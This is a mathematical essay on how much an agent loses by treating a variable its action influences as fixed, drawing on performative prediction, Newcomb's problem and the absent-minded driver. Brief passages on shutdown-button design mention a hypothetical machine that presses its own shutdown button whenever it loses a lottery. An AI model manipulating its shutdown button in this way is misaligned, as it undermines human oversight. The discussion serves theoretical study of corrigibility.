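V(a, a') − V(a, a'') = Σ_b [P(B=b | a') − P(B=b | a'')] × E[u | B=b, a]

The differences in brackets add up to zero, so the formula describes moving some probability from certain values of B to others. Let τ be the largest amount of probability that a change of action can move, and ρ the largest difference that B can make to expected utility while the action stays the same. Then

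δ ≤ τ × ρ

For the student, studying raises the chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.9, so τ is 0.7. Passing instead of failing is worth 9 to someone who studies and 7 to someone who doesn't, so ρ is 9. The product, 6.3, equals the range of the first row of his table. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, τ is 0.8 and δ is $800,000. The loss is $799,000, so the bound can be nearly exact.

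A designer may not be free to reduce τ. People are supposed to press a shutdown button if the machine does something they object to and leave it alone otherwise, so a button that works well has a τ close to 1. The designer can then limit δ only by limiting how much the button affects the machine's utility.

For a firm that makes predictions, an outsider may be able to measure the influence directly. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines performative power so that an investigator can estimate it without knowing the firm's objective or the structure of its market. On a video platform, for instance, the investigator could measure how much changing the recommendations alters the time people spend watching a certain kind of video. The paper compares a firm with little of this power to a price-taker, a seller too small to affect the market price.

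When the choice is continuous, a small influence can matter even less than the product suggests. Wang and colleagues show that a stable model loses at most

2(εL)²/γ

As before, ε is the data's sensitivity to the model, L is the penalty's sensitivity to the data, and γ is the penalty's curvature. Halving the influence divides this bound by four. The model and its data are both close to the optimum, where small errors cause little loss.

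Perdomo and colleagues give an example that follows this pattern. Each person has a feature X of either 1 or −1, and a model predicts an outcome with probability 1/2 + θX. The real probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so the prediction partly fulfils itself. With a squared penalty, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). From their formula for the risk, the loss is

μ²ε² / ((1 − ε)²(1 − 2ε))

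For small ε, this is close to μ²ε². If μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, retraining adds about 0.0006 to an optimal risk of 0.2.

However, the bound is weak if L is large. In the example from Miller and colleagues where retraining finds the worst possible model, L is proportional to the largest model allowed. With models from −10 to 10, the bound is 112.5, but the real loss is 25. A choice between separate actions, such as taking one box or two, has no such protection, because the agent can't change its action by a small amount.

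### Whether the best action can last

The equilibrium rule allows an agent to do a* for certain only if a* is a best reply to itself, meaning that no other action looks better against a copy that does a*. Otherwise, the agent can at most include a* in a lottery, as the agent with the three coloured boxes did when it took the red box two times in three.

The fixed-distribution rule has no such restriction, because R' need not match what the agent does. Suppose the designer of that agent sets R' to an even chance of a red or green prediction. The agent then expects £105 from the red box and £100 from each of the other two. It takes the red box every time and gets £120, so it loses nothing, although it underestimates its winnings by £15. Under the equilibrium rule, its estimate would have been accurate but it would have earned less. But a designer usually needs to know the diagonal to find an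 R' that works this well.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) relates an optimal model to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a move and allows for how the others will respond. It relates a stable model to a Nash equilibrium, in which the player takes the others' behaviour as given. In these terms, the loss is what the agent gives up by not treating its own choice as a commitment. If the best action is a best reply to itself, the agent has no reason to abandon it even when it takes B as given.

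As in the school example, there may be no action that is a best reply to itself. Perdomo and colleagues describe a forecast between 0 and 1 whose outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 1/2, and 1 if it is lower. The penalty is the squared error. Retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1, each with a penalty of 1. The best forecast is exactly 1/2, with a penalty of 1/4. An institution that started there would see an outcome of 0 and change its forecast to 0. Retraining on its own data would therefore raise its penalty by 3/4.

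Even if the best action is a best reply to itself, an agent following the equilibrium rule may choose something else. In the stag hunt, hunting hare is as stable as hunting stag, and always leaving is also stable for the driver who would get 10 by always continuing. The result then depends on where the agent starts and how it chooses among stable options.

### What a shared goal adds

When the two slots stand for sub-agents with the same goal, the best plan is always among the stable ones. Emmons and colleagues credit Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner with pointing out that the best joint strategy for a team with one payoff is an equilibrium. If any member could raise the payoff by changing only their own part, the strategy wouldn't be the best. Aumann and colleagues found that the same is true of the absent-minded driver's best plan. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) obtains a similar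 result for an absent-minded person who responds to another bargainer's offers. The best reply she would plan in advance is also the best one when an offer arrives.

This result requires the sub-agents to choose separately. The three-action game is symmetric in its two slots, with V(l, r) = V(r, l) and so on, but its best action is not a best reply to itself. In that game B copies the real action, so no sub-agent can choose the other slot's action separately.

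If each sub-agent draws its action independently from the same odds, an equilibrium agent's fictional value equals its real value, so it can't overrate its own plan. Its loss then comes only from underrating the best plan, and is at most δ. For the driver paid 1, 0 or 10, continuing is worth 10 if he also continues at the other junction and 1/2 if he leaves there, so δ is 9.5. Always leaving loses 9, which is almost the full bound. The driver loses this much even though he has no conflict of interest with himself, because leaving at each junction is right given that he leaves at the other.

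Finding a stable plan is also much easier than finding the best one, which is NP-hard. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that every game has a plan that no player can improve by causal reasoning at a single information set. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that optimisation algorithms are well suited to finding such plans.

Judging a large change by its effect at one junction can also mislead. *Imperfect-Recall Games* warns that such estimates may be unreasonable far from the current plan. In the original problem, a driver who always leaves gets 0, and his expected payoff initially rises at a rate of 4 per unit of probability shifted to continuing. At that rate, always continuing would be worth 4, but it is worth only 1.

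### Losses the bounds do not cover

The proofs assume that the diagonal of V is the agent's real expected utility. This assumption fails if the calculation cuts a connection between B and the rest of the world that the agent did not create. In the example where a coin decides whether a human presses the button, the machine has no influence on the button, so τ and δ are both zero and the bounds would allow no loss. But the machine averages 1.5 instead of 2.5. Its mistake affects every column equally, so comparing columns can't reveal it.

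If we fix the button's odds and condition on its position, a plan that never leads to a press has no score, because part of its row is missing. If the best plan is one of these, we can't calculate how far the agent underrates it. Conditioning can also make ρ very large even when the button has no effect. For the machine that presses its button whenever it loses a lottery, ρ is the whole prize.

The bounds also don't cover logically impossible suppositions. In the five-and-ten problem, the payoff depends only on which bill the agent takes, so there is no B to ignore and δ is zero. The agent still loses $5, because its estimate for the $10 bill doesn't come from any entry in the table. Only the gap between the real payoffs limits a loss of this kind.

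### Questions to ask of a new case

The order matters, because a wrong answer to an early question makes the later calculations meaningless.

1. Does B respond to the action really taken, to a separate draw from the same odds, or to neither? The answer settles which cases in the table can really occur.
2. Does putting the same action in both slots give the ordinary expected utility? If not, look for a hidden common cause, a condition that can't occur under some plans, or an impossible supposition.
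3. How much can the action change the odds of B, and how much does B matter once the action is fixed? The product limits δ. If the best action's lead on the diagonal is more than 2δ, the loss is zero.
4. Is one action best in every column? If so, check its place on the diagonal. For every rule except the shared-odds rule, its distance from the top is the loss.
5. Which rule does the agent follow? If B responds to the real action, the unconstrained and shared-odds rules lose at most δ, and so does an equilibrium agent that settles on one action. The fixed-distribution rule, or an equilibrium lottery, can lose nearly twice as much.
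6. Is the best action a best reply to itself? If not, an agent that follows the equilibrium rule, or a system that keeps retraining, will leave it even if it starts there.
7. If it is, what else is a best reply to itself, and what would lead the agent to one rather than another?
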